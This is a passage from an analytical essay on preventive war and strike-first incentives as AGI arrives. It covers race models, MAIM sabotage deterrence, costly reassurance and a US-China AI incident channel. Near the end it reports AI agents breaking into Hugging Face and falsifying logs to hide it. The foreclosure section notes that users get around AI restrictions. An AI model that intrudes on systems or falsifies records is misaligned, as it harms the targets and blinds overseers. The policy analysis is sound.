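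Leaders may also value their state's independence more than their citizens do. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* raises the possibility that leaders would refuse to give up national autonomy even when global coordination required it. Such a refusal could contribute to a war, though it would not cause one by itself.

### Would nuclear retaliation still work?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues against the idea that a state with AGI could gain a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. To escape retaliation, the state would have to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving, and Fearon thinks it could do neither.

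A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. If the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 targets, its chance of destroying all of them would be only about 13 percent. Even at 99.9 percent per target, there would be an 18 percent chance that at least one survived. The defender can also add decoys. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI could make military deception more effective and so help nuclear deterrence hold.

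A perfect missile defense would be no easier, because a state can deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses. A desperate state might smuggle small weapons into its rival's cities. Fearon expects nuclear states to respond to the threat of cyberattacks by cutting their command systems off more thoroughly from outside networks.

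He also doubts that an economic boom driven by AI would give a state much power over a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* similarly concludes that nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure against a China that seeks dominance in AI.

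The threat of nuclear retaliation weakens the motive for preventive war. B's surviving weapons limit what A can take after the shift, which lowers Δ, and A's weapons make an attack by B now much more destructive, which raises d. If retaliation held Δ to 0.1, B would attack only if war destroyed less than about 9 percent of the stakes, and a war between nuclear powers could easily destroy far more.

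Fearon's argument is strong against the claim that AI will cancel nuclear deterrence, but it leaves some danger. He accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against today's forces, and that states would need time to adapt. In a crisis before they adapted, each side might fear the other more. He also sets aside possibilities so extreme that nobody could plan against them, such as AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI. Leaders who wrongly believed that their deterrent was about to fail would have the same reason to attack as if they were right.

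### Racing, pausing and shared disaster

A government that fears its rival's AI can also try to build its own first. Whether that makes sense depends on what the government expects to happen if it holds back, and three models of the race differ on this. All three include the possibility of a disaster in which people lose control of the AI, which would threaten humanity, not just one state.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race to build superintelligent AI. The first is that this AI would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states know this and put survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but argue that racing is a mistake if they are true.

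One reason is that an American project would give China or Russia a rational motive to attack the data centers and chip factories it depended on. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack preemptive, but it would be preventive, since its purpose would be to stop a future shift in power. Another reason is that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own developers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge might have too much power for democracy to survive.

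They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Suppose each state gets 10 if both hold back, 6 if it races alone, −5 if both race, and −10 if only its rival races. A state should then race only if it thinks its rival is more than 44 percent likely to race. If racing alone were worth 15, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The recommendation of restraint therefore depends on the claim that even the winner of a race would be worse off than under mutual restraint.

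Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result with a model of two players who decide when to deploy AGI. In a simplified version, deploying first costs 20 and brings a prize of 100 with probability 0.7. With probability 0.3 it causes a disaster that costs both states D. A state that lets its rival deploy first gets no prize but suffers the same disaster. Its two choices are worth

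deploying first: 0.7 × 100 − 20 − 0.3D = 50 − 0.3D, and

letting the rival go first: −0.3D.

Deploying first is better by 50 whatever D is, because the disaster lowers both payoffs equally. If D is 200, deploying first is worth −10 and letting the rival go first is worth −60, so the state deploys even though it expects a net loss. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region".

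A larger disaster widens this region. With no rival, a state would deploy only for a prize above about 114 when D is 200, or above about 457 when D is 1,000. In the race, each state deploys for any prize above about 29 at either value of D. A worse disaster therefore makes deployment unwise for more prizes without deterring the racing states. For the same reason, Tan expects that smaller AI disasters would not slow the race.

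All this assumes that the rival will deploy anyway and is just as likely to cause a disaster. If the rival took more care and had only a 10 percent chance of causing one, letting it go first would be worth −0.1D. The state would then deploy first only if D was below 250. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which cooperation can last if the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of being first. In that model states choose before the race begins, while in Tan's they are already in it.

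One of Tan's remedies is sharing the prize. In the simplified version, a state would have no reason to go first if second place guaranteed it more than about 36 percent of the prize. But if the prize includes a decisive strategic advantage, nobody can force the winner to share it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing to make their AI safe. The paper assumes a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if a state wins by racing, and none if it wins after pausing. A safe victory has a payoff of 1, and losing control of the AI has a payoff of −C, where C can be much larger than 1.

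A simplified version with two equal states shows how the size of the disaster, C, can matter. Suppose a state that races wins 80 percent of the time against one that pauses, and the loser gets nothing from a safe outcome. If both race, each gets 0.425 − 0.15C. If only one races, it gets 0.68 − 0.12C and the other gets 0.2 − 0.12C. If both pause, each gets 0.5.

| Cost of losing control, C | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races | Likely outcome |
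|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race | Race | Both race |
| 4 | Pause | Race | Depends on trust |
| 10 | Pause | Pause | Both pause |

The states always race if C is below 1.5 and always pause if it is above 7.5. C does not cancel out here because a state that pauses lowers the total risk of disaster. The risk is 15 percent if both states race and falls to 12 percent if one pauses, and the pausing state might still win safely.

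When the states are unequal, Roussel and colleagues find one more possible outcome, in which the leader pauses and the state behind it races to catch up. They also find that pausing is more attractive when the winner would gain a smaller advantage, or when there is some uncertainty about whether superintelligent AI is possible. They argue that governments and the public increasingly see losing control of AI as very damaging, but they rely partly on opinion polls, which are a weak guide to what a government would do if it feared defeat. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding existential risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

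In the simplified version of Tan's model, neither state can attack the other. Suppose one of them could stop its rival's project with a strike, at a loss to itself of 20. If the rival was about to deploy and D was 200, the strike would replace an expected loss of 60 with a loss of 20. If D was 1,000, the strike would replace an expected loss of 300 with the same loss of 20. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision to race, but a larger disaster makes stopping the rival more attractive.

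### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this motive in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). As Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the three predict that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligent AI alone. They expect that fear to drive those powers to stop the rival by force, through cyberattacks on data centers or physical strikes on the computers and power supplies that training needs. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

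MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction, which its name recalls, because a state has to act before its rival's project succeeds. It is closer to Debs and Monteiro's game about secret weapons programs, in which a 37.5 percent chance of getting proof in time was enough to deter the rival from arming. If success is worth 400 to the rival instead of 40, as a decisive strategic advantage might be, that chance has to exceed about 89 percent to deter it.

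That standard is hard to meet for AI. A spy or a satellite might reveal a new data center, but a better method could make existing computers much more useful without any visible change. Defenders of MAIM can answer that the largest projects use enormous amounts of electricity and employ many people, some of whom may talk to foreign intelligence services. Such evidence makes it easier to know that a project exists than how close it is to success. A government that cannot tell how close a project is may attack one that was years from completion or wait until it is too late.

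The sides would also need a shared understanding of what would provoke an attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and relies on facilities that outsiders can observe, while civilian and military AI are often functionally identical and closely integrated. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligent AI would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would sit outside the ordinary economy. They could be right about a separate government program. But private companies now develop the most advanced models and sell access to them, so a commercial product and the start of a bid for dominance may look the same.

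Gradual progress makes red lines even harder to draw. Suppose each of 15 new models shifts the chance of victory by 0.03, for a total of 0.45. No single shift would justify a war that destroyed more than about 3 percent of the stakes. But as Krainin showed for slow shifts in power, a state that foresees the whole series may still attack before the first one, while a state that doesn't might keep waiting until it could no longer attack.

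### What an attack could achieve

Bombing one data center would not stop a project that could move its work to others. Developers can keep copies of a model elsewhere, and the researchers would still know how they built it. Spreading the computers across many sites or putting them underground would make the project even harder to stop.

Supporters of sabotage can reply that the most advanced training still needs large concentrations of chips and power, and that a delay might be enough. Data centers are vulnerable to missiles, and TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that Iranian missile strikes on Amazon data centers knocked some American military capabilities offline. But disrupting a service is easier than ending a research program, and a delay helps only if the attacker can use the extra time to catch up or reach an agreement.

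Suppose B expects to lose 500 if A gains a decisive advantage and thinks there is a 20 percent chance of this, so its expected loss from waiting is 100. B would lose 10 from a strike that stayed limited and 1,000 from a nuclear war. Even if the strike were sure to stop A's project, B should attack only if the chance of nuclear war is below about 9 percent. If the strike had only a 50 percent chance of stopping the project, the limit would be about 4 percent. If B were certain both that A was about to gain the advantage and that a strike would stop it, the limit would rise to about 49 percent.

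Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might hope to keep the war limited, especially if it used cyberattacks or conventional weapons. A strike on American data centers would not necessarily lead to a nuclear exchange, because the United States would have its own reasons to avoid one. But it would have to decide how to respond while under attack, perhaps without knowing whether more strikes were coming.

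A covert cyberattack is less likely to start a war, and the victim may mistake it for an ordinary technical failure. Mueller notes that such attacks are hard to attribute, which makes them more tempting but weakens MAIM as a deterrent. A state will not give up a project for fear of sabotage unless it expects the sabotage, and the clearest warnings are also the most likely to provoke a response. Repeated small attacks might also lead the victim to expect a larger one.

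MAIM is therefore most likely to work when both sides can see large projects early, agree on what they would not tolerate, and can disrupt a project without killing people. If projects are dispersed and hard to observe, the same theory gives a frightened government a reason to strike before it has good evidence.

### How likely is an attack?

Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND judged in 2025 that preventive attack over advanced AI is unlikely. There is good reason to agree, because before attacking, leaders would have to believe that their rival was close to success, that its advantage would be intolerable, that a strike would work and that they could bear the retaliation. If they gave each of these an independent 50 percent chance, the chance that all four were true would be about 6 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be about 41 percent.

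But leaders may not judge these questions separately. A leader frightened enough to think a rival's AI would end the state may also be quick to believe that the rival is close to building it and that a strike is the only hope. Many American officials were probably almost certain in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. RAND's judgment is also a weak guide to a future in which AI has begun to weaken nuclear forces, because the case for restraint relies so heavily on the fear of retaliation.

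Expectations about AI may matter more than the technology for some time. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives an all-out race and makes it dangerous. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, which would give an attacker less to gain.

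In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research group in Washington, published *Superpowers and AGI*, which drew much more attention. The report sets out to explain how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI emerges. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, also considered what the United States might do if China was about to develop AGI first. A TechRadar headline summed this up as a proposal to bomb Chinese data centers.

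The sentences TechRadar quotes from the report are more careful. They describe a state that has fallen behind and might "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" by infiltration or cyberattack. Cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The last option, an attack with missiles and bombs, "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". The report lists these as options and does not call for bombing China, though it does treat an attack on a nuclear power as something the United States might consider.

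*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, published in China's state-run Global Times, responded to the harsher reading. It called the report highly inflammatory and compared talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It stressed that both countries have nuclear weapons, and suggested that ideas from CNAS might become official policy because its staff often move into government. The newspaper has an interest in making American intentions look threatening, but Chinese planners may share its worry. If they now think an American strike is more likely, they have more reason to hide their projects or prepare a strike of their own.

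### How sudden could the shift be?

A state has a motive for preventive attack when it expects to fall behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the most advanced American models are months ahead of China's. So for now, under this theory, China has a stronger reason than the United States to consider a preventive attack, although the American debate is mostly about striking China.

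A lead of a few months would not normally decide much. If the United States led by six months, China would probably have similar models before the United States could turn its own into large numbers of new weapons. Fearon emphasizes this delay. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, trained forces and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. Katzke and Futerman add that a state that thinks it can still win the race has less reason to start a war over it. But Roussel and colleagues find that the pressure to race is greatest when two states are nearly level.

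The lead could become much more important if AI took over most AI research. Suppose this made research ten times faster in the leading country but not yet in the other. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at today's pace. Tan assumes something like this when he gives second place a payoff close to zero. AI companies report that their systems already do a growing share of this research, while people still set the priorities. Those reports make a rapid jump in AI capability more plausible than it was a few years ago, but they are weaker evidence for a tenfold speedup, because new models also need chips, electricity and time-consuming experiments.

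To raise its chance of winning a war from 50 to 95 percent, the leading state would have to turn its better AI into working military forces before its rival caught up, and those forces would have to overcome the rival's nuclear weapons. The current gap between the United States and China doesn't suggest that either country is close to doing this. A cyberattack that disabled an opponent's military communications could come sooner, since it needs no new factories. It might give one side a large but temporary advantage in a conventional war, for example over Taiwan.

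Even a small chance that advanced AI would give the United States a decisive advantage could worry Chinese leaders. That chance would rarely justify a war, but they might see sabotage as a far less destructive option. An American government that fell behind could reason the same way.

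## What removes the incentive to strike first?

In the model of preventive war, patient states fight if Δ(1 − d) is greater than d, where Δ is the coming shift in power and d is the fraction of the stakes that war destroys. In the model of surprise attack, they fight if 2f(1 − d) is greater than d, where f is half the first-strike advantage. A government that fears an attack can therefore try to reduce Δ or f. It can also try to correct its rival's beliefs about its weapons and aims. Making war more destructive, as nuclear weapons do, would also work, but any war that still happened would be far worse.

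### Shrinking the shift in power

A rising state can gain by limiting its own strength. In the first example of preventive war, B attacked because A's chance of winning was about to rise from 40 to 70 percent. If A could keep its chance from rising above 68 percent, peace would be worth slightly more to B than war, and A would get 10.34 instead of 6.4.

Slowing the shift can also help prevent war. If A's chance of winning rises to 70 percent in three yearly steps of 10 points, B has three good years instead of one, and peace is worth 10.4 to B. But when both states are very patient, as in the earlier example of slow decline, three good years are not enough.

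Eighteenth-century European governments often responded to a rival's gains by demanding land of their own, a practice called territorial compensation. Fearon sees this as an answer to the commitment problem. The added land gives the rival's neighbors taxes and recruits, so they no longer have to rely on the stronger state's promises. By 1772, Russian victories over the Ottoman Empire had brought Austria and Russia close to war. Prussia promoted a deal in which all three states took land from Poland instead. They avoided war with each other, but Poland lost about 30 percent of its territory.

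Compensation fails if governments misjudge what the land is worth, or if giving it up changes the military balance abruptly. Compensation is also harder when the new strength comes from knowledge, because a leading state that shares its discoveries with a rival cannot take them back if the rival misuses them.

In 1922 the United States limited its own strength, much as A does in the example. It had the industry to build a far larger navy than Japan's, but under the Washington Naval Treaty it scrapped many warships, some of them still under construction. The treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. Battleships took years to build and were very hard to hide, so a violation would have been visible long before it mattered. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later, leaving the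 United States free to carry out the naval buildup that worried Nagano in 1941.

### Making a first strike less useful

A second-strike capability removes most of the gain from striking first with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a 1990 joint statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set out to remove incentives for a first strike by prioritizing forces that could survive one.

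The incentive to strike first depends on how many warheads each missile carries, as well as on how well the missiles are protected. Suppose two rivals have 100 missiles each, and destroying a missile on the ground takes two warheads. If every missile carries ten warheads, an attacker can destroy all 100 of its rival's missiles with 20 of its own. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires all 100 of its missiles can destroy only 50.

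Armies can also reduce f by moving apart. In their 1979 peace treaty, Egypt and Israel agreed to keep Egyptian troops and tanks out of the part of Sinai nearest Israel, where Egypt could station only lightly armed police. An Egyptian army would have to cross the desert before invading, and Israel would see it coming. Such a zone gives the other side more time before it has to decide whether to strike, but it does not prevent an attack, since an army can cross it quickly. In May 1967, Egypt moved its army into Sinai within days.

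Some defenses increase the first-strike advantage. In the earlier table of nuclear forces, destroying 80 of a rival's 100 missiles was useless. If the attacker also has missile defenses that can stop 14 of the remaining 20, its loss falls from 1,000 to 300. The same defenses would be much less useful against all 100 missiles, so the rival may conclude that they are meant to support a first strike.

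Protecting weapons also does not remove the fear of decline. A state with invulnerable submarines may still worry about what a rising rival will demand in ten years. And mobile or hidden weapons are hard to count, which makes it harder to verify limits on how many each side has.

### Inspection and its dangers

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the risk of revealing military secrets to inspectors prevents many agreements. Inspectors have to see enough to prove that a state is keeping its promises, but what they see may help an enemy attack it. If no level of access is both informative enough and safe enough, the states keep arming even though both would prefer a limit.

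In the earlier example of a suspected weapons program, an inspection that found nothing lowered the attacker's suspicion to 18 percent, just below the 20 percent that would justify a strike. Suppose the inspection also reveals to the attacker where the air defenses are, which reduces its loss from striking to 15 instead of 20. The threshold then falls to 15 percent, so the attacker strikes a state that has just passed an inspection. A better inspection, one that would find a program nine times out of ten, would lower the suspicion to about 4 percent, well below the threshold even if the same information leaked.

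In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange plans of their military bases and let each other photograph them from the air. Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range bombers than many Americans feared, so photographs might have calmed those fears. But they would also have shown American planners how weak the Soviet force was and where to find it, which is partly why the proposal failed.

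The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 worked much better. By 1991, the two countries had destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, almost 2,700 in total. Because the treaty banned the whole class, a single missile would have proved a violation, and inspectors did not need to count the weapons each side kept. American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, where they could X-ray part of a permitted missile inside its container to check that it was not a banned one. By then, satellites had shown each side much of what the other had, and both could still retaliate from submarines.

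Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. The United States withdrew in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied.

### Costly reassurance

Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot observe what a government intends to do with the ones it keeps. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) explains that to show its aims are peaceful, a state has to make a concession that a peaceful state would risk and an aggressive one would not.

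Suppose a government thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to be peaceful, but will cooperate only if it is at least 80 percent sure. The rival can try to win its trust by scrapping its tanks. A peaceful rival keeps tanks only as insurance, so it loses 4 points by scrapping them and gains 10 from being trusted. An aggressive rival wants to use its tanks, so it loses 12 points and gains 9. Only a peaceful rival would scrap them, so a government that sees this happen can safely cooperate. If the rival scrapped only a quarter of its tanks, it would lose 1 point if peaceful and 3 if aggressive. If that were enough to win trust, both types would do it, and the government couldn't tell them apart.

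Kydd applies this to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. A Soviet government that planned to invade Western Europe would have been very unlikely to do this. The signal was weaker if the Soviet Union could no longer afford those forces, since an aggressive government might then have cut them too. Soviet economic decline was serious, and scholars still disagree about how much of Gorbachev's policy it explains.

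### Could a state with powerful AI prove its restraint?

Reassurance becomes harder if a state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival. They doubt AI will make such an advantage possible, but think fear of it could be enough to cause a preventive attack.

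They identify two difficulties. The "power shift" problem is that an incentive that restrains the United States today may not restrain it once it is far stronger. For example, a trillion-dollar fine might seem trivial to a country that AI had made enormously rich. The "type shift" problem is that the country's aims may change, because new leaders take office or because the prospect of dominance changes the old ones. Suppose a rival is 95 percent sure that the present American government would show restraint, but thinks that each of the next five changes of government carries a 10 percent chance that an aggressive one takes over for good. The rival should then see only about a 56 percent chance that restraint will last through all five.

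The usual costly signals work poorly under these conditions. In the tank example, trust was worth only 9 to an aggressive state. If trust lets that state avoid an attack until it can dominate everyone, trust might be worth 500, and the state will readily scrap its tanks to gain it. For this reason, Patell and Guest think sunk costs are weak evidence of restraint. Costs that a state incurs in installments have the same weakness, since it incurs them whether or not it keeps its word.

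Tying hands is more promising because it penalizes a government only if it breaks its word. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if the United States benefited. Other governments might no longer be able to punish him.

A larger penalty for attacking might remove the incentive to strike first. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. This might still fail if the United States valued dominance more than the chips, or if it could recover them by attacking. Patell and Guest consider such an arrangement far outside normal policy.

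All these signals are meant to make attacking less attractive, but they leave the option in place. Patell and Guest describe "foreclosure guarantees," which would remove it. For example, the United States might build AI that could not design certain weapons, or that refused to help anyone use them for a first strike. If rivals could be sure of this, they would not have to trust American intentions.

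Nobody can yet reliably build such a guarantee. Users often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. An AI system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor that did not refuse. Rivals would also need to know that no secret system existed, which might require tracking most of the large computing facilities in the United States. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies here too, because close inspection could reveal how to build more capable AI or which sites to attack.

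Patell and Guest also suggest more ordinary measures, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave, and giving Congress more say over the use of force. They admit that a new law might miss the most important case, a rapid attack by AI-designed weapons. For example, one proposed definition of "significant armed conflict" covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Publicly restricting such weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that the United States expected to have them soon.

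A state can more easily reassure rivals about its restraint if they are unsure whether it will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose a rival would lose 1,000 if the United States gained such an advantage and used it against that rival. By attacking now, the rival would certainly prevent this but lose 300, so it attacks if it thinks the larger loss is more than 30 percent likely. If it is sure that the advantage is possible and that the United States will get it, American signals must lower its estimate of the chance of aggression below 30 percent to prevent an attack. If it thinks each of those two things is only 70 percent likely, it will not attack even if it puts the chance of aggression at 60 percent. At 50 percent each, it would not attack even if it were certain that the United States would use the advantage against it.

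The reassurance may not have to last forever. A rival that expects to catch up in five years needs to believe in American restraint only until then. This makes modest measures worth taking seriously, but it also means that reassurance would be weakest when a rival became convinced that a lasting advantage was close.

### What a hotline can do

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In 1963 the two governments set up the first hotline between Washington and Moscow, a direct teletype link. During the Six-Day War, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying toward the area only to investigate.

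A message helps most when an attacker would find it hard to fake. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a country's hospitals, and its government thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a rival did it on purpose. If it was an accident, the rival calls with convincing technical evidence 80 percent of the time. If it was deliberate, the rival successfully fakes such evidence 10 percent of the time. A convincing call lowers the suspicion to about 16 percent, but the lack of one raises it to 87 percent. A hotline can therefore make a crisis worse if the rival does not yet know that its own system caused the damage, or if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

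A hotline cannot solve a commitment problem. Japan and the United States were still negotiating when Japan attacked in December 1941. Japan's leaders feared what the United States would be able to do later, and faster communication would not have changed that.

### The US-China AI channel

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where the Chinese one uses "AI". InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

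In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, said the US and Chinese governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He thought one likely trigger for notification would be an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, breaking into computers in either country. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. Falsified logs could delay a warning or make it harder to believe.

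On 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The dialogue's next exchange was due that month. Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether either government counts that discussion as the exchange. Trump said they favored at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Neither government has announced whether the channel is operating, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*.

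Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments have not explained how they would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult because a person who approves whatever a computer recommends looks much the same from outside as one who makes the decision.

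The agreements could still become more useful if officials on both sides worked out procedures and practiced them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

Even a working channel would mainly reduce the danger that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Washington sees such limits as a way to protect its lead, but if they work, they also increase the shift in power that might prompt China to consider sabotage.
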